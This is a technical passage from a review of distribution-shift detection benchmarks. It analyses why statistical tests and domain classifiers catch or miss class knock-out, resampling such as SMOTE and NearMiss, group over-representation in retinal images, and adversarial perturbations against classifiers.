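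The raw-pixel KS test has little chance of detecting a class knock-out with 1,000 images. Removing an entire class changes the distribution of any one pixel by at most 0.1, and with 784 tests an alarm on MNIST requires a gap of 0.102. At 10,000 images the required gap is 0.032. A half knock-out can produce a gap of up to 0.047, but a 10% knock-out produces at most 0.009. In the reproduction, the test's median p-value stayed at 0.39 or higher up to 1,000 images and fell below 0.05 only at 10,000, for the half and complete knock-outs. MMD's median p-value was significant only for complete knock-outs, starting at 500 images.

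### Knock-out and single-class targets in tables

The 2021 tabular benchmark includes a knock-out shift and an "only-one" shift, which keeps a single minority class. The detection rates are for 1,000 rows.

| Detector | Knock-out | Only one class left |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prediction test | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Hard prediction test | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Feature test on raw columns | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Feature test on random projections | 0.09 | 0.47 |
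| Feature test on principal components | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Domain classifier | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The prediction tests detect knock-out most often, while the domain classifier, which did well on noise, detects none. Even the soft prediction test has a low detection rate, largely because the shifts are small. In a table with two classes, a KS test on 1,000 rows from each side needs a gap of at least 6.6 percentage points to detect a shift. Removing 25% of the larger class changes its share by at most 7.2 points, and by less than 6.6 if it had more than about two thirds of the rows. Even with a perfect model, the test would therefore detect this removal on only the three to five most balanced of the 15 two-class tables. It would detect a 40% removal on ten of them.

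Detectors cannot realistically catch class knock-out in very unbalanced tables, because it barely changes the class proportions. In the credit card data, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, and removing 40% of the legitimate ones raises that share to only 0.28%.

The rates for a single remaining class are harder to understand, because the shift is enormous. A class can go from a quarter of the rows to all of them, and a few dozen rows should be enough to show that. The most likely cause is how the benchmark builds its target sets. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt drew 2,000 target rows and then applied the shift, so a table whose smallest class has 4% of the rows would keep about 80 rows, and the credit card table would keep three or four. The smallest class has less than 6% of the rows in eight of the 21 tables. A detector that failed on those eight and succeeded on all the others would score 0.62,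 close to the soft prediction test's 0.60. This may be a coincidence, but either way 0.60 should not be read as the detection rate for 1,000 rows of a single class.

### Why a weak model misses the shift

The equation in step 3 of the proof, q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y), also determines how much of a shift the predictions reveal. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt use it to construct the worst case. Let λ be the eigenvalue of C closest to zero and v its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, so that C v = λ v. If the class proportions move by a distance a in the direction v, then

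q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (a v) = λ a v.

The true proportions have moved by a, but the predicted ones have moved by only |λ| a, so detecting the shift takes about 1/λ² times as many examples as it would with a perfect classifier. As λ approaches zero, the test's p-value approaches what it would be without any shift.

In a two-class problem, λ is the share of ill patients that the model flags minus the share of healthy patients that it flags. For the two pneumonia models compared earlier, λ is 0.88 and 0.30.

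With more classes, overall accuracy can be a poor guide. For example, a digit classifier might be perfect on eight digits but label 40% of fours as nines and 40% of nines as fours. It is 92% accurate, and λ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If five percentage points of the data change from fours to nines, the predictions move by only one point, and the hard prediction test needs about 25 times as many images. A change of the same size from zeros to ones moves the predictions by the full five points.

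Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing candidate models by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. Computing it requires labels only for source data. In their MNIST experiment, both this value and the detection rate rose with further training. If the matrix is close to non-invertible, the user can merge the classes that the model confuses. The test then can't detect changes in the relative proportions of the merged classes, but it still covers other changes in class proportions.

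The experiment described earlier, which corrupted a growing share of the random forests' predictions, measured this effect. The table gives the soft prediction test's detection rates on 1,000 rows for knock-outs alone.

| Mean accuracy of the model | 87% | 75% | 63% | 52% | 44% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, knock-out | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rate falls from 0.28 to 0.00, though not steadily. The rise to 0.13 at 52% accuracy is probably noise. The same corrupted models also detected two selection-bias shifts at a rate of 0.13, while the intact models detected them at only 0.04 and 0.10, so some of these alarms may well be false.

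The fall is steeper than random answers alone should cause. If a share r of the predictions is random, the change in the predicted proportions shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. Corrupting half of them should therefore quadruple the sample size needed to detect the change, but not remove the signal. The reported accuracies suggest that the corruption was harsher. Random answers for half the predictions would leave a mean accuracy of about 63% on these 21 tables, but the benchmark reports 40%, so most of the replacements must have been wrong answers.

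On a table with two classes, swapping half the predictions for the other class makes λ zero, so no sample size would be enough for the hard prediction test. The experiment confirms that a bad model ruins the test, but an ordinary decline in model quality would do so more slowly than the experiment suggests.

### Combined shifts

In practice, class proportions and inputs often change together, and the image benchmark includes two such combinations. In one, the target contains only class 0, and 10%, 50% or 100% of its images also undergo a medium rotation, displacement and zoom. In the other, half of the target images are transformed in the same way and a varying share of class 0 is missing.

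| Shift and detector | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only class 0, transformed: soft prediction test | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only class 0, transformed: MMD on untrained autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knock-out, half transformed: soft prediction test | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Knock-out, half transformed: MMD on untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
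| Knock-out alone: soft prediction test | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

With 20 images, the soft prediction test catches a target made up of a single class every time. The share of class 0 rises from 10% to 100%, so with a good classifier the gap in its predicted probability is about 0.9, and a gap of only about 0.55 is needed for detection with 20 images on each side. The image changes are hardly necessary for this result. The much lower tabular rate of 0.60 with 1,000 rows supports the suspicion that many of the tabular targets had few rows left.

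In the other combination, the image changes account for most of the detection. With 100 images, the detection rate is 0.93 for the combination, 0.67 for a medium image change alone and 0.07 for a knock-out alone. The higher combined rate is not evidence that the two shifts reinforce each other, because the combination always transforms half of the images, while a third of the comparisons for the image change alone transform only 10%.

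The reproduction by Pullu and colleagues needs the same caution. Its raw-pixel KS test needed 10,000 images to detect a knock-out but only 50 to detect combined shifts, even when the perturbed fraction was 10%. That fraction covers only the part of the shift that varied. In half of these comparisons, the target still consisted entirely of class 0, and in the other half, the experimenters had still transformed every second image.

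## Subsampling, under-sampling and over-sampling

Selection bias often depends on an example's features, whereas class knock-out removes examples at random. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt mention web surveys, which under-represent people with limited internet access. Four shifts in their 2021 tabular benchmark imitate this kind of bias. At 1,000 rows, the feature test on raw columns detected two of these four shifts on every table, but only 11% of knock-outs.

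### How the benchmark creates the four shifts

Joint subsampling keeps each target row with a probability that decreases with the row's distance from the mean of all rows. The distance is computed over every column, so a row can drop out because of one extreme value or many slightly unusual ones. A medical study that admits mostly typical patients would produce similar data.

Feature-by-feature subsampling, which the benchmark calls subsampling, drops rows based on each column separately. Rows with low values in a column are unlikely to be kept, as when a survey reaches few people with low incomes. The published code, Dataiku's *Drift Detectors Benchmark*, applies this rule to all columns.

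The paper does not give the probabilities, which matter because a row may have to be kept in a draw for every column. Suppose half of the rows count as low in each column, half of those are kept, and the columns are independent. Each draw then keeps three quarters of the rows, but only 5.6% are kept across ten columns, or about 113 of the 2,000 target rows.

Under-sampling keeps half of the rows, with preference given to those close to the smallest class. It uses NearMiss-3, a rule from the Python library imbalanced-learn. Modellers normally use this rule to shrink a large class before training. The steps below are for a table with two classes and follow the *Under-sampling* chapter of the library's user guide.

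1. For each minority row, find the nearest majority rows and put them in a pool. In imbalanced-learn's *NearMiss*, the reference page for the method, the default is three.
2. Discard every majority row outside the pool.
3. For each row in the pool, calculate the average distance to its nearest minority rows, again three by default.
4. Keep the rows with the largest averages until the majority class has the desired size.

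The first two steps leave a pool of majority rows that border on the minority class, and the last two favour the more distant of these rows. Each minority row adds at most three rows to the pool, so a tiny minority class gives a tiny pool. According to its documentation, the version of the rule in tidymodels, a collection of packages for the R language, then keeps the whole pool and returns fewer rows than requested.

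Over-sampling replaces half of the rows with new rows interpolated between existing ones. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt took this technique from imbalanced-learn too. The library's two best-known interpolation methods, SMOTE and ADASYN, share a formula, which imbalanced-learn's *Over-sampling* gives as

x_new = x_i + λ (x_z − x_i),

where x_i is an existing row, x_z is one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if a 40-year-old who earns $30,000 has a neighbour aged 44 who earns $38,000, then λ = 0.25 creates a 41-year-old who earns $32,000. SMOTE starts from any row of the class, while ADASYN creates more new rows where other classes are close by.

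*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011) chooses x_z from the five nearest neighbours. The text places the new row on the line between its two parents, but the pseudo-code draws a new random number for each column, so the new customer could also be 43 and earn $31,000. Chawla and colleagues designed the method for training classifiers on rare classes. When they repeated the same few minority rows instead, decision trees learned very narrow regions around those rows.

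The two kinds of subsampling depend only on the features, so both are covariate shifts. Under-sampling with NearMiss-3 depends on the class too, and over-sampling by interpolation adds synthetic rows, so both can also change how the label depends on the input.

### Detection rates

The rates below are for 1,000 rows.

| Detector | Joint subsampling | Feature-by-feature subsampling | Under-sampling | Over-sampling |
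|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature test on raw columns | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain classifier | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature test on principal components | 0.38 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature test on random projections | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Soft prediction test | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Hard prediction test | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The tests on features do better than the tests on predictions in every column. For under-sampling, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also tested whether the detectors' average ranks differed significantly. The first three detectors in the table needed significantly fewer rows than either prediction test.

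Principal components missed most Gaussian noise, but they have the best average rank on joint subsampling, under-sampling and over-sampling. These shifts probably remove outlying rows or pull them inwards, which changes the data along the directions in which it varies most. Principal components keep those directions.

On feature-by-feature subsampling, the raw-column test has a mean detection rate of 0.71 across the 21 tables, with a standard deviation of 0.45. That is about the largest standard deviation possible with this mean, so the test must have detected the shift nearly always on about 15 tables and nearly never on the other six. The failures could come from tables with many columns, if the subsampling leaves only a few dozen rows in them.

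The soft prediction test has two published rates for this shift, 0.42 in the main comparison and 0.10 in the experiment that weakened the deployed models, from the run that left them intact. The paper does not explain the difference. Ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because the two experiments differ by at most 0.08 on the other nine shift types. The 0.42 fits the main comparison better, because the hard prediction test scored 0.29 there and did not beat the soft test on any other shift. Using 0.10 instead would lower the soft test's average over the four selection-bias shifts from 0.37 to 0.29, and the test would still rank fifth of the six detectors.

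On under-sampling, the gap between the soft test (0.45) and the hard test (0.04) probably comes from rows near the border between classes. A model may give a typical majority row a 2% probability of being in the minority class and a border row a 30% probability. The soft test can detect this difference, but the hard test can't because the predicted class is the same. The soft test also depends heavily on the model. When the forests' mean accuracy fell from 87% to 75%, its rate fell from 0.45 to 0.20 on under-sampling and from 0.52 to 0.36 on over-sampling.

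### Random removal and removal by rule

Knock-out and under-sampling both remove rows, yet the domain classifier detected none of the knock-outs and all of the under-sampling. The change in the inputs has two parts:

q(x) − p(x) = Σ_y (q(y) − p(y)) p(x | y) + Σ_y q(y) (q(x | y) − p(x | y)).

The first sum is the effect of the change in class proportions, which is the only effect label shift has. The second is the effect of changes within the classes. Removing examples at random makes the second sum zero, apart from sampling error, but removing them by a rule can make it large.

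Suppose a bank has 16 customers. Twelve repaid their loans, and their debts were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 thousand dollars. Four defaulted, with debts of 8.4, 10.4, 12.4 and 14 thousand dollars. An analyst who wants classes of equal size has to remove eight of the customers who repaid.

NearMiss-3 first pools the three repaid debts nearest to each defaulter, which gives 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their average distances from their three nearest defaulters are 3.4, 2.4, 1.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3. The rule keeps the four debts with the largest averages, which are 7, 8, 9 and 11, because the average for 11 is slightly larger than that for 10 before rounding.

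| Version of the data | Repaid debts, thousands of dollars | Share who defaulted | Share of all customers owing 6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 to 12 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Random removal (one possible draw) | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 50% | 25% |
| NearMiss-3 | 7, 8, 9, 11 | 50% | 0% |

NearMiss-3 and random removal change the class proportions equally, but NearMiss-3 also deletes every small debt. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of debt is 0.375 after NearMiss-3 and would average about 0.17 after random removal. The number of examples a KS test needs grows as one over the gap squared, so on a large table with these proportions, it would need about five times as many rows to detect random removal as to detect NearMiss-3.

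The tabular benchmark seems to have gone further and left the class proportions nearly unchanged. In the adult table, the smaller class has 24% of the rows. Raising that share to 50% by under-sampling would almost certainly have moved the proportions of predicted classes by more than the four percentage points that a chi-squared test needs with 1,000 rows on each side. Yet the hard prediction test detected under-sampling at a rate of only 0.04, compared with 0.15 for knock-out. The benchmark therefore probably removed or replaced rows in all classes, so the feature tests detected changes within the classes rather than re-balancing.

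Over-sampling has the same two parts. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, derive them for a minority class with share π₁ and density f₁. If a modeller adds synthetic rows with density g and total weight w, the log-odds that a row at x belongs to the minority rise by

log(1 + (w/π₁) × g(x)/f₁(x)) = log((π₁ + w)/π₁) + r(x).

The first term on the right is the same for every x and amounts to giving the class more weight. The remainder r(x) is zero everywhere only if the synthetic rows have the same distribution as the real ones. Copying minority rows at random therefore changes only the class proportions, while interpolation usually also distorts the distribution within the class.

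That distortion shrinks as the number of minority rows grows. Hassanat and colleagues cite proofs that SMOTE's rows then approach the true minority distribution, because neighbours lie closer together. If a modeller used interpolation to enlarge a class that already had very many rows, the result would be close to plain label shift, and feature tests would lose most of their advantage.

Resampling is another reason not to use the training set as the reference. If a hospital has balanced that set with SMOTE, a feature test may raise an alarm on the first day of deployment, even though the patient population has not changed.

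### How interpolation changes a column

Interpolated values lie between those of their parents, so they vary less. If a column has variance σ² and neighbouring rows have a correlation ρ in that column, interpolation reduces the variance of the new rows to

σ² (1 − (1 − ρ)/3).

The variance falls by at most a third, and it falls by that much when neighbours are no more alike in the column than random rows. This is common for a column that contributes little to the distance between rows.

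Columns with repeated values change more. Suppose a column is 1 for the 30% of customers who have a mortgage and 0 for the rest. Interpolating between a customer with a mortgage and one without gives a value such as 0.4, which no real customer has. If neighbours match only as often as chance predicts, 49% of the new rows have a zero, instead of 70%. Replacing half of the table with these rows creates a KS gap of 0.105. With 1,000 rows on each side, that is enough to trigger an alarm even after correcting for several hundred columns. The imbalanced-learn guide describes a variant, SMOTE-NC, that avoids impossible values by giving each new row the most common category among its neighbours.

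The gap is much smaller for continuous columns. Replacing half of the rows creates a gap of at most about 0.02 in a normally distributed column and 0.05 in an exponentially distributed one, while even a single KS test needs a gap of 0.061 to detect a shift at this sample size. The benchmark includes tables that consist mostly of continuous measurements, such as MagicTelescope, but the feature test still detected over-sampling on all 21 tables. Interpolation between neighbours alone is unlikely to explain this. The rows used as parents may also have been a biased selection. The average rank of each of the six detectors differs by at most 0.3 between under-sampling and over-sampling, which supports this guess.

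The domain classifier may also have benefited from how close interpolated rows lie to their parents, the real rows they were made from. Hassanat and colleagues prove that the real row nearest to an interpolated row is one of its parents with a probability that does not fall to zero as the sample grows. If a parent is in the classifier's training half and the interpolated row is in the held-out half, a random forest can identify the interpolated row by its position.

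### Why joint subsampling escapes tests on single columns

No detector exceeded 0.38 on joint subsampling, although the shift can be large. For example, a simplified rule might keep the half of the rows nearest the mean in a table with 20 independent, normally distributed columns, each with variance 1. Half of the original rows lie beyond the cut-off distance but none of the kept rows do, so a KS test on distance from the mean would have a gap of 0.5 and need only about 15 rows from each sample.

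The gap in any single column is much smaller. In 20 dimensions, a row is usually far from the mean because of many moderate deviations rather than one extreme value. The average squared distance from the mean is 15 for the kept rows and 25 for the removed ones, but this difference is spread over all 20 columns. The variance of each column falls only from 1 to 0.75, which gives a KS gap of about 0.03. With 1,000 rows on each side, the 20 corrected tests require a gap of 0.082, so they would need roughly 7,000 to detect the shift.

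The best possible domain classifier would reach 75% accuracy in this example, because the total variation distance is 0.5. The benchmark's random forest detected only 10% of the joint subsampling shifts. Its trees split one column at a time, so they need many splits and many rows to approximate a boundary that depends on the sum of all the columns.

Principal components do better than raw columns when the columns are correlated. If one component accounts for most of each row's distance from the mean, keeping the nearest half of the rows removes nearly every row outside the middle half of that component's values. A quarter of the source rows lie below that middle half, so the gap is close to 0.25. Each raw column shows only part of this change.

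MMD, which compares whole rows, might suit this shift, but the tabular benchmark left it out.

### Over-represented patients and images

In practice, selection bias often means that one group supplies more of the data than before. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such shifts with 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients at several hospitals. The deployed model, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They created shifts by restricting the target set to one group, such as images from female patients or images of merely adequate quality. Every target image would have been ordinary in the source data, so an outlier detector would be of little use.

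They compared three detectors at a significance level of 0.05:

- a domain classifier, also a ResNet-50, whose statistic is the difference between its average outputs on source and target images
- a deep kernel test, which is MMD with a kernel that a neural network learns from source and target images
- the soft prediction test on the five grade probabilities

The first two need source and target images for training in addition to those they test. False alarm rates stayed close to 5% for all three.

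A group's share of the source limits how well any detector can do. Suppose the group has distribution g and makes up a share π of the source, and the other images have distribution h. The source is then πg + (1 − π)h and the target is g. They differ by (1 − π)(g − h), so a domain classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − π/2. The table gives this limit and the results for 500 test images from each of the source and target.

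| Target contains only | Share of the source | Highest possible accuracy | Training images per side | Domain classifier's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases or similar conditions | 10% | 95% | 500 | 1.00 |
| Images of adequate quality | 40% | 80% | 500 | 1.00 |
| Female patients | 60% | 70% | 30,000 | 0.79 |
| Latin American patients | 70% | 65% | 2,000 | Close to 1.00 |

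The ethnicity results follow the formula fairly well. White, African and Asian patients each made up 11% or less of the source. When the target contained only one of these groups, both the domain classifier and the deep kernel test detected the shift every time, with 500 or fewer training images. When the target contained only Latin American patients, the difference between source and target was just 30% of the difference between the groups, and only the domain classifier detected the shift.

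The formula does not explain why a shift to female patients was so hard to detect. The factor for this shift is 40%, which is more favourable than the 30% for Latin American patients, but the domain classifier needed 15 times as many training images and still missed a fifth of the shifts. With 1,000 training images, its detection rate was 0.04, no better than chance. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, so the images of men and women probably differ only slightly.

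The soft prediction test did well when the shift changed the model's grades. With only 100 test images, it detected the shift to patients with additional conditions every time. The domain classifier also detected this shift every time, after training on 500 images from each side. The soft prediction test did worse on shifts in image quality, and it did not detect the shift in sex or the shift towards Latin American patients.

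The choice of network also matters. Koch and colleagues trained three domain classifiers on 1,000 images from each distribution to detect the shift in image quality.

| Domain classifier | 30 test images | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Network with four convolutional layers | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The deep kernel test could handle only images 96 pixels wide, instead of 512, because it compares images in pairs and the larger ones took too much memory. Image size explains only part of its poor results, because with 500 test images at the same 96-pixel width, the domain classifier detected 98% of the quality shifts and the deep kernel test detected 42%.

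Koch and colleagues also tried a target set of images too poor in quality to interpret, a kind absent from the source data. This shift was far easier to detect. With 100 training images each from the source and the target, the domain classifier and the soft prediction test each needed about 50 test images to detect it every time, and the deep kernel test needed about 200.

A hospital's data will rarely switch to a single group overnight, so the study also tested shifts that over-represented low-quality images by factors of 5, 10 and 100. Detection rates rose with the factor, and the domain classifier lost less power on the weaker shifts than the other two tests did. But even the weakest of these shifts is large. If the factor multiplies the odds of drawing an image of adequate quality, a factor of 5 raises the share of such images from 40% to 77%. The experiment therefore does not cover a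 gradual change of a few percentage points, which would require far more images to detect.

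## Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a model give a wrong answer. People may not notice the change, and the true label stays the same. For example, a model may classify an altered photograph of a cat as a truck. This is a covariate shift because the inputs change while the true relation from input to label does not.

Rabanser and colleagues altered images with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. If x is an image, y its true label, f the model and ℓ the loss, the altered image is

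x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ ℓ indicates whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each pixel moves up or down by the same amount ε. On a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 changes a colour value by about 3% of the full range. The description of the 2019 experiment does not include ε.

### Why a small change has a large effect

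If a model's score for a class is a weighted sum of D pixel values, with weights of equal size w, the gradient sign method changes each value by ε in the direction that moves the score the same way, for a total change of D × ε × w. Random noise with standard deviation ε pushes some terms up and others down, so the score typically moves by only √D × ε × w. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the attack moves the score about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as noise of the same strength. Real networks are not linear, but the same accumulation of many small changes explains much of their weakness to these attacks.

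Faint noise and adversarial perturbations can look equally harmless but affect the model very differently. The attack should be easy to detect with a test on the model's outputs but hard to detect with a test on raw pixels.

### Detection rates on images

The image benchmark confirms the first expectation. Each rate covers 30 comparisons, in which 10%, 50% or 100% of the images were adversarial.

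| Detector | 10 images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prediction test | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |

The soft prediction test detected small Gaussian noise at a rate of only 0.10 with 1,000 images, compared with 0.83 (25 of 30 comparisons) for adversarial perturbations. In ten of the 30 comparisons, only a tenth of the images were adversarial, so the test must have detected the shift in at least five of those ten. By the dilution rule, a detection under those conditions requires a gap of roughly 0.6 or more among the adversarial images alone. Changes in the predicted class can hardly produce such a gap, because each class starts with about 10% of the images. The test probably also responds to tiny but consistent rises in the probabilities of classes that the model does not predict.

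The 2026 reproduction by Pullu and colleagues confirms that tests on raw pixels rarely detect adversarial shifts. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections detected none of these shifts. MMD on raw pixels detected 7%, or one comparison in 15, which could be a false alarm. A faster version of MMD based on random Fourier features detected 15%.

The pixel-wise KS test fails because the attack changes the distribution of each colour value too little to trigger an alarm. If a colour value is spread evenly between 0 and 255 and the attack raises it by 8 in every image, the gap between the cumulative distributions is 8/255, or 0.031. With 3,072 tests and 1,000 images on each side, an alarm requires a gap of 0.108, and even with 10,000 images it requires 0.034. The real gap is smaller still, because the attack raises the value in some images and lowers it in others,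 and these changes largely cancel.

MMD seems to detect the attack more easily on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Its median p-value across both datasets was about 0.02 on batches of 500 to 1,000 images, all adversarial. Since it almost never detected the attack on CIFAR-10, it must have done so nearly every time on MNIST. This may be because any change to the digits' black background stands out. The raw-pixel KS test's median p-value stayed above 0.05 at every batch size and perturbed fraction.

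Rabanser and colleagues list adversarial shift among the easily detectable shifts, whereas Pullu and colleagues call it the hardest to detect. Each description fits the evidence in its own paper, because the reproduction did not run a test on the model's outputs.

### Two attacks on tabular data

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt attacked the numeric columns in 25% or 50% of the rows. Because a random forest has no useful gradient, they chose two attacks that need only the model's outputs. The zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from how the model's probabilities change when the input changes slightly. The boundary attack starts from a row that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original row while keeping the prediction wrong.

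The detection rates are for 1,000 rows.

| Detector | Zeroth-order attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature test on raw columns | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Domain classifier | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Feature test on random projections | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Feature test on principal components | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Soft prediction test | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Hard prediction test | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The expectation from images holds less well here. The feature test on raw columns has the highest detection rate for both attacks, and for the zeroth-order attack it detects twice as many shifts as the soft prediction test. For the boundary attack, the soft prediction test does nearly as well as the feature test. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt write that this perturbation is too subtle for the domain classifier, but the classifier's detection rate of 0.70 is almost the same as the soft prediction test's 0.72, and their average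 ranks are also nearly equal, at 3.00 and 2.95.

The boundary attack shows why the hard prediction test can miss an attack that fools the model. In a two-class problem, let s be the share of rows that the model assigns to the positive class. If an attack reverses the predictions for a random share δ of the rows, the positive share becomes

s + δ(1 − 2s).

With s = 0.3 and δ = 0.25, the share rises from 30% to 40%, and 1,000 rows are enough to detect the rise. With s = 0.5, the share stays the same no matter how many predictions are wrong, because the errors in the two directions cancel.

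The soft prediction test can still detect the attack in the balanced case. The boundary attack stops near the point where the prediction would change back, so the altered rows have probabilities close to 0.5. If the model was nearly certain about every row before the attack, moving a quarter of them close to 0.5 creates a gap of 0.125. With 1,000 rows on each side, the test needs a gap of only about 0.066 to detect a shift in a two-class table.

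This advantage depends on a good model. In the experiment with corrupted predictions, the soft test's detection rate for the boundary attack fell from 0.73 with the intact forests to 0.33 at a mean accuracy of 52%.

### Why columns differ from pixels

A table row has far fewer values than an image, so an attack must change each one more. In the weighted-sum example, moving the score by a given amount takes a change per value 256 times as large with 12 columns as with 3,072 pixels. A change that large may be visible in single columns, where the KS test on raw columns could detect it.

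Detection also depends on the model under attack. Thousands of tiny input changes can add up to change a neural network's output, but a random forest's output changes only when a value crosses a threshold in one of its trees. If a tree splits at 0.5 insurance claims, the attack must raise a zero above 0.5, for instance to 0.51. The KS test and the domain classifier can use such impossible values as evidence of a shift, as they can with Gaussian noise.

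Thresholds also make a forest hard to attack by estimating gradients. A small trial change usually crosses no threshold, so the model's probabilities stay the same and the estimated gradient is zero. The zeroth-order attack may therefore have left many tables almost unaltered. The feature test's results fit this explanation. Its detection rate of 0.43 has a standard deviation of 0.51 across the 21 tables, as it would if the test detected the attack on nine tables and missed it on the other twelve, perhaps because the attack had barely changed them.

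The low detection rates for the zeroth-order attack are weak evidence that detectors miss successful attacks on tables, because the benchmark does not report how often each attack changed the forest's prediction. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a detector missed a successful attack or the attack itself failed. It is also unclear whether the results would hold for a neural network trained on the same tables, which might be easier to fool with small changes.

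### Kernel tests built for adversarial data

The failure of MMD on raw pixels was known before the 2026 reproduction. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that MMD usually failed to distinguish the distribution of adversarial images from that of clean ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues obtained the same result on CIFAR-10 in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and traced it to how researchers had applied the test. Their own version of the test changed the kernel, its settings and the calculation of the p-value.

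Their kernel compares images mainly by the deployed classifier's own features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer. In a ResNet-18, this layer separated clean from adversarial images better than the four earlier ones they examined. For two images x and y, the kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) s(x, y) + c] q(x, y).

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Because q is part of the product, two images with identical features but different pixels count as different. The discrepancy is therefore zero only if the two distributions are equal, which a kernel on the features alone would not guarantee.

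Gao and colleagues then tune c and the widths of both Gaussian kernels on part of the data. They choose the values that maximise the estimated squared discrepancy divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the detection rate in large batches. They run the test on the remaining data.

The last change handles images that depend on one another, which can happen when an attacker generates many adversarial images from one original. The usual reshuffling assumes independent examples, so an ordinary MMD test on such data can raise false alarms in more than 5% of cases. Gao and colleagues replace reshuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that are correlated between neighbouring examples. The simulated distribution can then reflect the dependence.

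The resulting test, SAMMD, was evaluated against six attacks with ε between 6 and 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. With 500 images and ε = 8, it had the highest detection rate of the tests compared for every attack. Its false alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 4.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. Two other versions of MMD used features designed for spotting single adversarial images, and their false alarm rates were far above 5%. Such features react to almost any disturbance, including ordinary variation in clean images.

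*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) extends the idea beyond detection by training a denoiser to clean images before they reach the classifier. The training minimises the discrepancy between adversarial and clean data.

Hundreds of images are a lot to collect during an attack, so Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed *USAD* to detect attacks with far fewer. They argue that MMD mainly responds to changes in the features' average position, while attacks also change how widely the features spread and how stable they are. USAD combines a statistic for each of these properties.

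The first, variance discrepancy, measures the spread of a batch as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its images. If that average is 0.40 among clean images and 0.30 in the new batch, the spread rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The statistic is the square of the difference, here 0.01. The MMD formula includes the same two averages, so MMD can also respond to a change in spread, though apparently less well in small batches.

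The second statistic measures how much each image's features vary when faint random noise is added to the image several times. Adversarial images tend to lie close to the border between two classes, where small disturbances should change the features more. The test uses MMD to compare these patterns of variation between the clean and new images.

The table gives detection rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small gradient steps from a random starting point. The attack changed each colour value by at most 4. In the last two columns, the batch of 50 also contained clean images. MMD-DUAL is an existing test that combines several kernels.

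| Test | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 50, with 40% adversarial | 50, with 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Stability under noise alone | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| USAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

USAD needs only 10 images to detect an attack when all of them are adversarial. Like the benchmark detectors, it becomes weaker when clean images are mixed in, and SAMMD does no better than chance when 20% of the images are adversarial. In these mixed batches, the variance statistic alone does better than USAD, so adding the second statistic reduces power.

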